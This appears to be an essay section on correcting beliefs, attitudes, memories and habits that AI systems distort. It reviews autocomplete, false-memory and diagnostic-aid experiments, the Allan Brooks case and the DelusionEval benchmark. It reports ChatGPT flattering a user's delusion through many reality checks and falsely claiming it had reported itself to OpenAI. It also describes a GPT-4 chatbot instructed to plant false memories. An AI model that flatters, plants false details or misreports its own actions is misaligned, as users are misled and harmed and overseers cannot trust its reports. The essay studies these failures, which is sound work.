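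An experiment on accuracy labels comes closer to testing the effect of a bad record. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026), 1,072 people read a false claim that falling gun ownership had cut violent crime in Kentucky, followed by a correction from an automated fact-checker. They then learned that the fact-checker was either 67 or 97 per cent accurate. Those told 97 per cent believed the claim about half a point less on a seven-point scale, even though both groups had read the same correction.

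People's existing views also mattered more when the accuracy figure was lower. Supporters of gun control were more likely than opponents to go on believing the claim, which suited their side, and this gap was wider when the fact-checker was supposedly 67 per cent accurate, though it remained at 97 per cent. An assistant's admission of error might work like a lower accuracy label, giving people who liked the false answer an excuse to keep it. Unlike the woman, who has no stake in milk, a man whose assistant has told him his business plan is brilliant has a stake in the answer. The data are from 2023. Because the experiment had no uncorrected group, it shows how the label changed the correction's effect but not how large that effect was.

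### Trust that the chatbot has not earned

The opposite danger is that a graceful correction restores too much trust. One participant took Drew's correction as a sign that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". But Drew hadn't learned anything, because the researchers had planned both the error and the correction before the conversation began. Sen and Lee rightly treat such remarks as evidence of how self-correction repairs trust, but this participant's trust rested on a false belief about the chatbot that the correction had created.

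A self-correction carries some information, because a system that catches its own errors is better than one that does not, but the user sees only the errors it catches. Suppose two assistants each make ten mistakes, and one corrects nine while the other corrects one. A user who sees a single correction from each cannot tell which assistant corrects more of its mistakes. Sen and Lee cite work by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people judged agents that corrected their own errors to be more capable than agents that made none. A provider that cared only about its ratings could therefore have a reason to let its assistant make errors and then correct them.

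Apologies are an even weaker signal. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged the answers of 14 models with scripted objections and analysed 32,340 replies. A third of the replies contained an apology, and 59 per cent of those kept the original claim. Keeping it was often right, since the objections were made regardless of whether the answer was correct. But a user who hears "I apologize" cannot infer that the model has revised anything. The models dropped their claim in 15 per cent of all replies and replaced it with a different one in only 1.5 per cent. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, notes that people who accept an apology signal that they recognize the other party's commitment to change. A chatbot can apologize without any change to the model that made the mistake. An admission may also come very late.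 ChatGPT spent about three weeks reassuring a Canadian user, Allan Brooks, about a supposed mathematical discovery, and conceded the error only after he had consulted another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

Many users seem slow to lower their trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 per cent of participants said that encountering hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, had not changed their trust, while 31 per cent described a significant loss. Unchanged trust may be reasonable for users who were already sceptical. For others, a correction should ideally lower trust in similar answers but still be believable itself. An assistant could try to do both by giving evidence the user can check, saying whether it or someone else found the error, and naming earlier answers that may share the fault. The woman could then believe what it says about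 calcium and still ask a pharmacist about her other tablets.

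## Attitudes, memories and habits that outlast the AI's help

Drew could take back what it said about spinach because it had made a definite claim. An AI system can also change people without making a claim that anyone could later withdraw. A writing tool can suggest one-sided ways to finish a sentence, and a diagnostic aid can mislabel the same kind of image until its users mislabel it too. A chatbot that interviews a witness can include a false detail in a question, and the witness may later remember having seen it.

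### Autocomplete with an opinion

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) asked 2,582 people in two experiments to write about a public issue. Many wrote with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. As some of them typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). A control group wrote without the tool. Another group also wrote without it, but first read a list of the model's arguments.

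Everyone then answered a survey with the question about testing hidden among unrelated ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the tool were nearly half a point closer to the position its suggestions supported than people who had written alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions cannot explain the whole shift.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote, which provided the baseline that the study of Drew lacked. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 generated the suggestions. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the model continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution forbids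 cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who used the tool moved towards the position its suggestions favoured, while the control group's did not move. Roughly three quarters of these users called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the tool had influenced them.

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch, who also worked on the newer study. More than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and significantly more likely to say they held the same opinion. The newer study also tried to undo this effect.

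### A warning and a debrief that made no difference

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the tool's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message detectably reduced the shift in attitudes. The researchers were surprised, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

The experiment could easily have missed a one-third reduction in a half-point shift, because its design needed at least four groups, which averaged no more than about 275 people each. If either message had removed most of the effect, though, the experiment should have shown that.

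The debrief was also a weak correction because it disclosed the bias without rebutting any of the arguments, whereas the debrief in the conspiracy experiments rebutted each false claim. Someone who learns that a tool was set up to oppose the death penalty still remembers its constitutional argument, and the tool's bias does not make that argument weaker.

It is also unclear what a successful correction would achieve here. An attitude to the death penalty is not a false belief, and the suggestions need not have contained anything untrue. A person who moves from 3 to 3.5 after reading a good argument may have no reason to move back. Researchers could use the baseline ratings to calculate a reversal share for the debrief, but a share of 1 would not necessarily be the right target. A fairer target might be the opinion people would have reached with suggestions from both sides. The control group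 wrote without suggestions, so its ratings do not show what that opinion would be.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, helps explain why the influence is hard to notice. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant presented, so the problem, as with paltering, was what had been selected. A writer who reread her essay after a debrief might still agree with every line.

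### Having written it oneself

Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of the shift to people working the biased views into their own writing. Their evidence is that the static list had less effect. That difference could have other explanations, because people saw the list all at once before the essay, while the tool offered phrases just as they were looking for something to say.

According to Dolan, attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. Williams-Ceci said more cautiously that attitudes shifted "even including" those people, which could describe an average over all participants. If these participants' views did change, they may have taken up the ideas even though they rejected the wording.

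She names three ways writing something might change what the writer thinks. People may adjust their attitude to fit what they have written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may infer from their own text that they believe it (self-perception). Or the arguments in the text may come to mind more easily than opposing ones (biased scanning).

If either of the first two accounts is right, a debrief should help, because it gives the writer another explanation for what she wrote. The debrief's failure does not count against either account, because most participants did not think the tool had influenced them, and a writer who considers the essay entirely her own sees no reason to discount it. If the third account is right, disclosure should do little, since it leaves one side's arguments in her head and adds none for the other. The obvious remedy would be to supply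 the missing arguments, but Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not test this, and they did not design the experiments to separate the three accounts. They measured attitudes only in the short term, so the half-point shift may fade without any remedy.

Mor Naaman, another of the researchers, told Science News that he now uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This is a sensible precaution, but forming a judgment alone first did not protect participants in one of the classification experiments described below.

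### A police chatbot and a getaway car

Memories of an event, unlike opinions on the death penalty, can be checked against what happened. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. A control group went straight to a memory test. The other participants first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One asked about a security camera where the robbers had left their car, although the robbers had come on foot.

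Some people answered these questions on a form, and others answered them for a supposed police chatbot that followed a fixed script. A third group talked to a police chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on their answers and was instructed to reinforce the false details. When someone said yes to the question about the camera, it told them they were right and added that the footage had probably captured the robbers' vehicle. When another participant was unsure whether any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. None of the robbers had a tattoo, but the participant later reported seeing one.

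All four groups took the memory test in the same session and again a week later. The table shows the percentage of answers to the five critical questions that accepted the false details.

| Group | Same session | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8 | 20.4 |
| Form | 21.6 | 29.2 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4 | 36.8 |

The figures are shares of answers, not of people. Participants in the GPT-4 group accepted an average of 1.82 of the five details in the first test.

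Chan and colleagues stress that the false memories from the GPT-4 chatbot had not declined after a week. But the control group's rate had nearly doubled, so the gap between the two groups narrowed from 25.6 points to 16.4. The first memory test may have caused that increase, since everyone answered questions in it about the false details, such as whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo. A week later, some people in the control group may have remembered the tattoo and forgotten that it came from a question. The narrower gap therefore doesn't show that the chatbot's influence was fading. The GPT-4 group also remained more confident in the false details, at 1.12 on a scale from 0 to 3, versus 0.68 in the control group.

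Some of these answers may not have been memories. The researchers counted any rating on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale, and a participant who didn't remember a tattoo but trusted the police chatbot's records could have given such a rating.

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, tested a more everyday situation. They had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest chatbot or one that slipped in false details, and the rest did neither. The misleading summary led to more false memories, and the misleading chatbot led to significantly more than the summary did.

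Neither experiment tested a correction. Chan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's flattering agreement can make false memories especially hard to correct, but the experiments on reversing false memories used human interviewers or written materials to plant them.

### Reversing a false memory

Telling people after the fact that they have received false information reduces its effect on their reports by around half, according to a 2014 meta-analysis by Blank and Launay, summarised in *Trained but still tricked* (Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2025). But in an experiment by Szpitalak and colleagues, described in the same paper, people who had received no false details answered fewer questions correctly after such a warning, apparently because they began to doubt what they had really seen.

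*Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* (Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues, 2021) examined memories of whole events. With help from participants' parents, the researchers invented plausible childhood episodes, such as getting lost or being in a car accident. After three interviews, 27 per cent of participants had a false memory if the interviewers had used little suggestion, and 56 per cent if they had used a great deal. Without yet revealing which episode was false, the researchers then explained that a memory can come from a photograph or a family story, and that people can remember things that never happened. The rates fell to about 15 and 25 per cent.

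Oeberst and colleagues describe this as a return to the level of the first interview, which would make the reversal share about 1. By then, however, the interviewers had already presented the invented episode as real. If nobody remembered it before the study, the shares are much lower:

little suggestion: (27 − 15) / 27 ≈ 0.44

heavy suggestion: (56 − 25) / 56 ≈ 0.55

A year later, after a full debrief, only 5 per cent still reported a false memory. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unringing the bell* that belief in the episode faded more slowly. After the explanations about memory, about 60 per cent of the participants under heavy suggestion still accepted that it had happened, and after a year about a quarter of participants still accepted or remembered it. Some of them may have been right, since their parents could have forgotten it.

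In their own experiment, Greene and colleagues falsely told 123 participants that they had got lost in a shopping centre at the age of five. At the end of the second interview, 17 said they remembered this, and another 64 believed it without remembering it. The interviewer then revealed that the researchers had made the story up, explained why, and described how memory can go wrong.

Immediately after the debrief, only 8 people still believed that they had gotten lost, but 13 still remembered it. Nine of those 13 remembered the event without believing that it had happened, which psychologists call a nonbelieved memory. The psychologist Jean Piaget could still picture his nanny fighting off a kidnapper long after he learned that she had invented the attack. Of the 101 participants who answered a follow-up survey three days after the debrief, 6 still remembered getting lost and 8 believed that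 they had.

Greene and colleagues cite strong evidence that belief in an event, rather than memory of it, determines behaviour. A person who pictures the robber's tattoo but knows that the image came from a chatbot is unlikely to describe it to the police. But in *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them*, 106 of 377 people described a memory they had come to disown, and their ratings suggest that they still partly believed some of these memories.

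False memories that were clearer and came to mind more easily were more likely to persist after the debrief. This is a concern with chatbots that supply extra detail, as the GPT-4 interviewer did, although Greene and colleagues did not vary how much detail people received. They also had no group without a debrief, so some of the decline over three days might have happened anyway. The drop in belief within a single conversation is less likely to have happened without the debrief.

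Bücken and colleagues had much less success with memories that seemed to come from the participants themselves. Each of the 294 participants heard from the researchers that they had earlier confirmed five childhood events, when in fact they had denied one. In that session, 18.4 per cent reported believing or remembering the false event. Before the next session, some participants received training in telling where a memory comes from, and the others did an unrelated task. False reports then rose to 25.5 per cent among the trained participants and 25.2 per cent among the rest.

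The training was general and did not identify the false event, so it resembled the autocomplete debrief more than the shopping-centre one. In both failures, people also mistook an outside suggestion for their own view or testimony. A reminder that memories can come from other people may not help someone who thinks the other person is repeating what she said.

### Learning a diagnostic aid's mistakes

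Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, measured what people did rather than what they thought or remembered. Participants played doctors who decided from tissue images whether patients had a fictitious disease. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was in the majority. Everyone first had to pass a practice test on this rule.

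A simulated AI then labelled each image for some of the participants. It labelled every image correctly except those with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones, which it always got wrong. In the second of three experiments, participants with the AI's help misclassified 35 per cent of these images, while those without it misclassified 6 per cent. After the help ended, the first group still misclassified 18 per cent of these images, compared with 5 per cent for the group that never had help.

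In the third experiment the error rate hardly fell, from 37 per cent with the AI to 33 per cent without it, even though the participants knew the AI was off. Another group did the task alone first and got only 7 per cent of the critical images wrong, but their error rate rose to 37 per cent with the AI's help. This result counts against relying on Naaman's precaution, although writing an essay is very different from counting cells.

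The mistakes also spread to images that had no correct label. Vicente and Matute added images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the second experiment, people who had worked with the AI put an average of 2.91 out of five of these images in the category that its errors favoured, compared with 2.15 for people who had not.

Vicente and Matute think it more likely that these people had picked up a new rule from the AI than that they had stopped looking closely at the images and needed time to start again. They argue that slow readjustment would not explain why the errors stayed so high in the third experiment or why they spread to new images. Participants already had the right rule from practice, and in the third experiment 80.7 per cent said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

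Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found a similar drift in an emotional judgment. People decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that chose "sad" too often. Before they saw any of the AI's answers, they called 49.9 per cent of the groups sad. In the last block of trials, they called 61.4 per cent sad before seeing the AI's answer for the same faces. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no such increase.

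Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their second phase followed the first in the same session, and participants had less than an hour to return to the old rule.

### A warning before the help began

The same researchers used a similar task in three new experiments to test whether a message at the start could prevent the carry-over (Vicente and Matute, 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*). In the first, some participants read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80 per cent were correct, and the rest read neither. In the other two, the warning said only that AI systems are fallible and can be biased. The table gives the percentage of errors on the images that the AI always mislabelled. For the second experiment, each figure is the average of two subgroups of equal size.

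| Experiment and group | First phase | After the AI's help ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no information | 29 | 19 |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20 | 13 |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13 | 7 |
| 2: no warning | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| 2: warning | 17 | 13.5 |
| 3: no warning | 35 | 24 |
| 3: warning | 32 | 15 |
| 3: warning, but no AI help | 4 | 6 |

The warned group did better in every comparison, but some of the differences are uncertain. In the first experiment, the groups did not differ significantly after the AI's help ended. In the second, the general warning significantly reduced errors. In the third, it made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice, but a larger difference afterwards.

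The third experiment gives the best estimate of the carry-over because it included people who never had the AI's help. The carry-over was 18 percentage points (24 − 6) without a warning and 9 points (15 − 6) with one.

Vicente and Matute emphasise that the warned group no longer differed significantly from the people who never had help, but this is weak evidence that the warning removed the carry-over. The difference had a *t* value of 2.08, which would be significant if it were the only comparison. The *p* value rose to .485 because the researchers corrected for comparing many pairs of groups and phases at once. After the same correction, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other either. All three experiments together most likely mean that a warning reduces the carry-over but does not remove it entirely.

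The warning had no detectable effect on how participants sorted the images without a correct label. In the second experiment, warned participants sorted 59 per cent of these images in line with the AI's bias, compared with 66 per cent for unwarned participants. People apparently became more careful with the images they could get right, but they may still have relied on what the AI had taught them when the rule gave no answer.

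None of the experiments from 2023 or 2026 tested a correction. The researchers ended the AI's help without telling participants which images it had mislabelled, so the errors in the second phase show only that a learned mistake persists when nobody corrects it. In a task this easy, a single sentence about the 40/60 images might remove most of the errors.

### What a correction can point to

Belief in the day at the shopping centre mostly disappeared within one conversation, even though false memories might seem harder to reverse than opinions about an essay topic. The debrief named that specific event, said it had not happened and explained where the story had come from. The conspiracy debrief could likewise address the specific claims in a transcript. The autocomplete debrief and the memory training told people only that they might have been influenced, without explaining how.

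Attitudes and habits may still be correctable, because nobody gave those participants an equally specific message. For the death penalty, such a message might give the strongest arguments the tool had left out, or ask the writer to draft a paragraph for the other side. For the tissue images, it might show people their wrong answers and the correct ones.

Whoever writes the message must also know what influenced the user. The finished essay is a poor record of that if suggestions can affect even the people who reject them. A writing tool would have to record the phrases it offered and which ones the user accepted, with some note of what it left out. Even then, the message would have to persuade the user that the tool had affected them at all, which most participants in the autocomplete experiments did not believe.

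An explanation may not be enough to correct a habit. An alternative explanation can weaken the continued influence effect, and the woman with the iron tablets learns something new when she is told about calcium. But the participants who copied the AI's mistakes already knew the rule about dark and light cells and had shown that they could apply it, so repeating it would teach them nothing. They may instead need practice on the images they get wrong, with feedback on each answer.

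## Allan Brooks and the 21-day conversation

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, had to find out for himself that a chatbot had misled him, whereas the researchers in the experiments knew which claim was false and chose when to reveal it. For most of May 2025, he took his doubts to that same chatbot. Nobody rated his beliefs on a scale, so we can't calculate a reversal share. But his dated messages show how a false belief grew over weeks, survived dozens of challenges and then ended within a day.

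### From a question about pi to a warning for the NSA

*Man vs. Machine*, a Toronto Life article (Milton, 2026), gives the fullest chronology. On 6 May, after watching a video about pi with his son, Brooks asked ChatGPT about it. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. Soon they had a theory in which numbers change over time, which ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics". By the evening of 8 May, it was telling Brooks, who had not finished high school, that the theory was worth patenting.

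ChatGPT then claimed that the theory had broken the encryption that protects banks and governments, and urged him to warn the authorities. On 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian federal police and others, attaching documents ChatGPT had prepared. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT told him this was because the discovery was so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him.

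According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI, he spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days. Milton's dates, 6 to 24 May, span only 19 days. Either way, the average is above 14 hours a day, so the total may include time when the conversation was open but not in use. The complaint presents only Brooks's side, and OpenAI had not filed a defence by March 2026, but much of the complaint consists of quoted messages.

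### More than fifty requests for a reality check

Brooks doubted the theory from the first day. His lawyers say he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and allege that it reassured him every time. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered "Not even remotely crazy." On 13 May he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only within their conversation. It replied that it was not role-playing, and that he would not be debugging code if this were just a storytelling engine.

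Brooks was debugging code, but this did not show that the code did what ChatGPT claimed. He had no training in computer science and could not tell whether it did. On 19 May he told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was having some kind of manic episode. ChatGPT answered that he was not deluded, partly because he had asked for peer review, verification and expert opinion, and so it treated his doubts as evidence for the belief.

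All the reassurances came from one system whose input included its own earlier answers, so the later ones repeated the claim but added almost no evidence for it. Brooks told the Canadian news channel CP24 (2025) that each request for a check drew him further in.

Other people did not reliably correct him either. Four old friends were enthusiastic when he sent them screenshots. His brother told him to snap out of it, but by then Brooks trusted ChatGPT more.

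### Two questions to Gemini

Brooks consulted Google's Gemini twice, and the first time made things worse. He asked a leading question, and Gemini answered that if the theory was viable, he would be a modern-day Einstein. ChatGPT wholeheartedly agreed with this answer. Gemini's conditional statement was arguably true, but it encouraged a false conclusion, like the true statements in the paltering experiment.

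On 24 May Brooks started a new conversation with Gemini and worded the question more neutrally, as a hypothetical. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He showed this answer to ChatGPT, which defended the theory, and then showed that defence to Gemini, which rejected it. After half an hour of passing messages between the two, he no longer believed in the theory, and ChatGPT admitted that it had all been false.

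Gemini told Brooks that ChatGPT was mirroring his excitement and producing text that sounded correct, without solving anything. This gave him another explanation for what had looked like evidence, including reports of cracked codes and successful benchmark tests, which simply withdrawing the theory would have left unexplained. Gemini also answered his objections one by one, as the debrief model did in the conspiracy experiments.

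Gemini probably wasn't the only reason Brooks changed his mind. He had just written to dozens of researchers about a supposed message from aliens, and their silence troubled him more than the security agencies' silence had. His doubts, the wording of his question and the conversation had all changed since the first attempt, and we can't separate their effects from a single case.

The correction also came too late to stop him from sending the warnings, presenting himself on LinkedIn as an independent researcher and letting his work slip badly enough for colleagues to notice. At the end of 2025 he left his job to work full time for the Human Line, a support group for people with similar experiences.

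### The report that ChatGPT never sent

After ChatGPT admitted the error, Brooks demanded that it report itself to OpenAI. It told him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When he asked for proof, it added that it had submitted several critical flags and that OpenAI's safety teams would review the session by hand.

None of this was true. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, discovered the deception when he studied the full transcript. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* that ChatGPT was so insistent that Adler wondered whether it had gained this ability since he left OpenAI. He asked the company, which confirmed that it had not.

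ChatGPT's claim that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI therefore gave Brooks another false belief, which was in one respect harder to correct. He could get a second opinion on the mathematics from another chatbot, but only OpenAI could tell him whether it had received a report. The false claim came in the same apologetic messages as the true admission that the theory was worthless, so the tone didn't help him tell them apart. A user who believes that staff are already investigating also has less reason to contact them.

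Brooks contacted OpenAI's support team, which, according to Adler, mostly sent generic or misdirected replies, including advice on personalisation settings. One agent eventually wrote that the case revealed "a critical failure in the safeguards". OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the system responds to people in distress.

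ChatGPT's explanation of its motives calls for the same caution. It told Brooks that it had reinforced the story because it saw logic, pattern and structure. It was producing a plausible answer to an angry question, much as it had produced plausible answers about encryption, and there is no reason to think it was consulting a record of why it had written the earlier messages.

His lawyers also treat ChatGPT's list of what he had been through, such as skipped meals and calls to security agencies, as a sign that OpenAI knew about his situation. That inference is weak because ChatGPT could have drawn the list from what Brooks had typed, without anyone at OpenAI having read it.

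OpenAI had tools that could have detected the problem. Adler ran these safety classifiers, which label messages automatically, on one conversation with more than 200 ChatGPT replies. They flagged about 86 per cent of the replies for unwavering agreement and 91 per cent for affirming that Brooks was unique. Adler told Nolan that the classifiers' output was not connected to the rest of OpenAI's safety process.

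### Why a long conversation resists correction

A language model writes a reply by repeatedly predicting what comes next in its context, which grows with every message. If a conversation opens with the claim that a recruiter has broken modern encryption, most of what the model has learned about such claims favours a sceptical answer. A week into Brooks's conversation, the context also contained many messages in which the assistant had named the theory, reported successful tests and denied that any of it was fiction. Another such message was a more natural continuation than an admission that the tests had never happened, which would have contradicted most of what the assistant had written.

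The same problem can arise with a small error. If an assistant has confidently recommended milk ten times and the woman with the iron tablets asks whether it is sure, the earlier recommendations in its context make it more likely to repeat the advice. It can still correct itself, and training can make that more likely.

Two other things worked against Brooks. ChatGPT still flattered him even though OpenAI had just withdrawn an unusually sycophantic update, and a new memory feature let it draw on his earlier conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can degrade in long chats. In a New York Times report excerpted by Longreads, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said that chatbots can have difficulty recognising that a long conversation has become absurd and changing course.

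The reporters, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, concluded that Gemini broke the delusion because it received the whole fantastic scenario in a first message, instead of building it up piece by piece. They also checked whether Gemini could slip into the delusion, and it did, according to If Anyone Builds It's *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of advanced AI. That is a second-hand summary of an informal test, with no indication of how often the model failed. But it suggests that Gemini's advantage on 24 May came largely from the fresh conversation and not from the model.

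Adler recommends that chatbots nudge users to end long sessions and start new ones. A new conversation starts without the accumulated text, unless saved memory brings it back. The user also has to ask a neutral question, as Brooks's first attempt with Gemini showed.

### 391,562 messages from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people's 4,761 conversations with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. The researchers drew up a list of 28 behaviours and had a Gemini model label every message. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority of human raters 77.9 per cent of the time.

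Much of what happened to Brooks also appears in these logs. Nine of the 19 involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and two involved a need to inform the authorities or other institutions. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages, and the users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of theirs.

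Conversations tended to continue longer after a chatbot attributed grand significance to the user, or claimed abilities or feelings it did not have. If such messages keep people talking, they also lengthen the context that a later correction has to overcome. However, the correlation may not be causal, because an absorbed user may both prompt grander replies and stay longer.

The logs show how often chatbots reinforced false beliefs, but mainly for one older model. The researchers replayed some of the conversations to test whether newer models would do better at the same points.

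### Replaying real conversations to newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 users. At every user message, the model under test received the original transcript up to that point and wrote one reply. Its replies were never added to the transcript, so they didn't affect later tests. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether each reply showed a particular behaviour.

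The table gives the percentage of replies that did so, for a selection of the models.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed grand significance | Misrepresented its abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.8 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 23.6 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7 | 45.1 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 22.3 | 19.1 |
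| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9 | 49.6 | 59.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 49.1 | 66.3 |

The first row is a misleading baseline that exaggerates every model's improvement. The researchers chose these conversations because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them, so almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, endorsed delusions less than half as often when the researchers ran it again. That drop accounts for 58 per cent of the apparent improvement from the original chatbots to GPT-5.4. The original systems may also have had instructions and saved memories that the replay left out.

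Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 in the same test is fairer, and still shows a large improvement, from 36.7 to 1.2 per cent. GPT-5.4 also discouraged self-harm in 70 per cent of the relevant replies, compared with 30 per cent for GPT-4o. But newer or larger models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than its predecessor, and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed delusions about as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Providers have released newer models since the test.

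The last column covers claims like ChatGPT's false claim to have sent a report to OpenAI, but it is probably the least reliable. In the earlier chat-log study, the labelling model and the human raters agreed on this behaviour barely more than they would have by chance. DelusionEval used a different judge with the same instructions.

More context made even GPT-5.4 worse in some respects. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages before the test conversations, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Each additional 100 messages raised the model's rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after adjusting for how often the assistant had already behaved that way. The model's own earlier claims may therefore explain only part of the problem, and length or something else in the conversation also seems to matter.

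Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. In its written reasoning, one of Alibaba's Qwen models often justified its replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. Brooks raised a real possibility when he asked ChatGPT about role-playing, but his transcript does not show whether ChatGPT had made the same mistake.

A test with an invented user gave a broadly similar ranking. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while a newer ChatGPT model and Claude tried to calm the user.

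DelusionEval measures whether a model stops reinforcing a false belief, not whether the user stops holding it. No user read the new replies. A model can score well by changing the subject, and a sound correction may fail to persuade someone who has heard the opposite for three weeks. The test also puts each model into a conversation where another chatbot had already reinforced the false belief, and a cautious model might have prevented the conversation from reaching that point.

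### Selected users and fixed beliefs

All the users in both studies reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or had relatives who did. Many came through the Human Line, and Brooks helped the researchers find participants. The chat-log study also excluded conversations without signs of delusion. The figures therefore don't measure how often chatbots mislead people this badly, or how many users ask for one reality check, get a good answer and move on.

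OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of a mental health emergency such as psychosis or mania. That estimate includes some people who would have been ill anyway, so it doesn't show how many a chatbot misled.

People who join a support group have usually come to see that their belief was false, and those who still hold it have little reason to join, so support groups also overrepresent people who recover. One of the 19 users in the chat-log study died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

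The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* points out that "AI psychosis" is not a clinical diagnosis. Moore and colleagues quote the standard psychiatric manual, which defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. Brooks kept his belief through his brother's objections and nine days of near-silence from the authorities and experts he had written to, but he abandoned it within about an hour when a source he was willing to consult gave him detailed counter-evidence. By that definition, his belief may have been closer to a strongly held mistake than to a delusion. His case is therefore weak evidence that a second chatbot could help someone with a fixed delusion.

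Joe Alary, another member of the support group, spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment for a supposed theory of physics. After a stay in a psychiatric ward, he refused mood stabilisers because his chatbot endorsed his doubts about them. He stopped believing in the theory when programmers he had hired found that his files contained only meaningless code. For others, evidence may play little part in recovery. Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis*, written by someone who spent time in hospital, credits sleep and medication with restoring the writer's sense of reality.

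## Assistants that store an error and bring it back

Brooks got a sceptical answer from Gemini partly because he asked in a fresh conversation. Saved memory can take away that advantage by bringing an old error into the new conversation, where the user may not notice it.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

As of late 2026, the main assistants write and save short notes about the user, such as "is allergic to peanuts", and can search the user's past conversations.

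ChatGPT does both. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can also draw on custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Its older memory is a list of notes, while the newer one is a broader summary that ChatGPT continually updates. ChatGPT looks through this material only when it seems likely to improve a reply. Users can read and correct the summary, but it may leave out things that ChatGPT can still use. A "Sources" list under a reply may show which chats or notes contributed to it, but the list isn't always complete.

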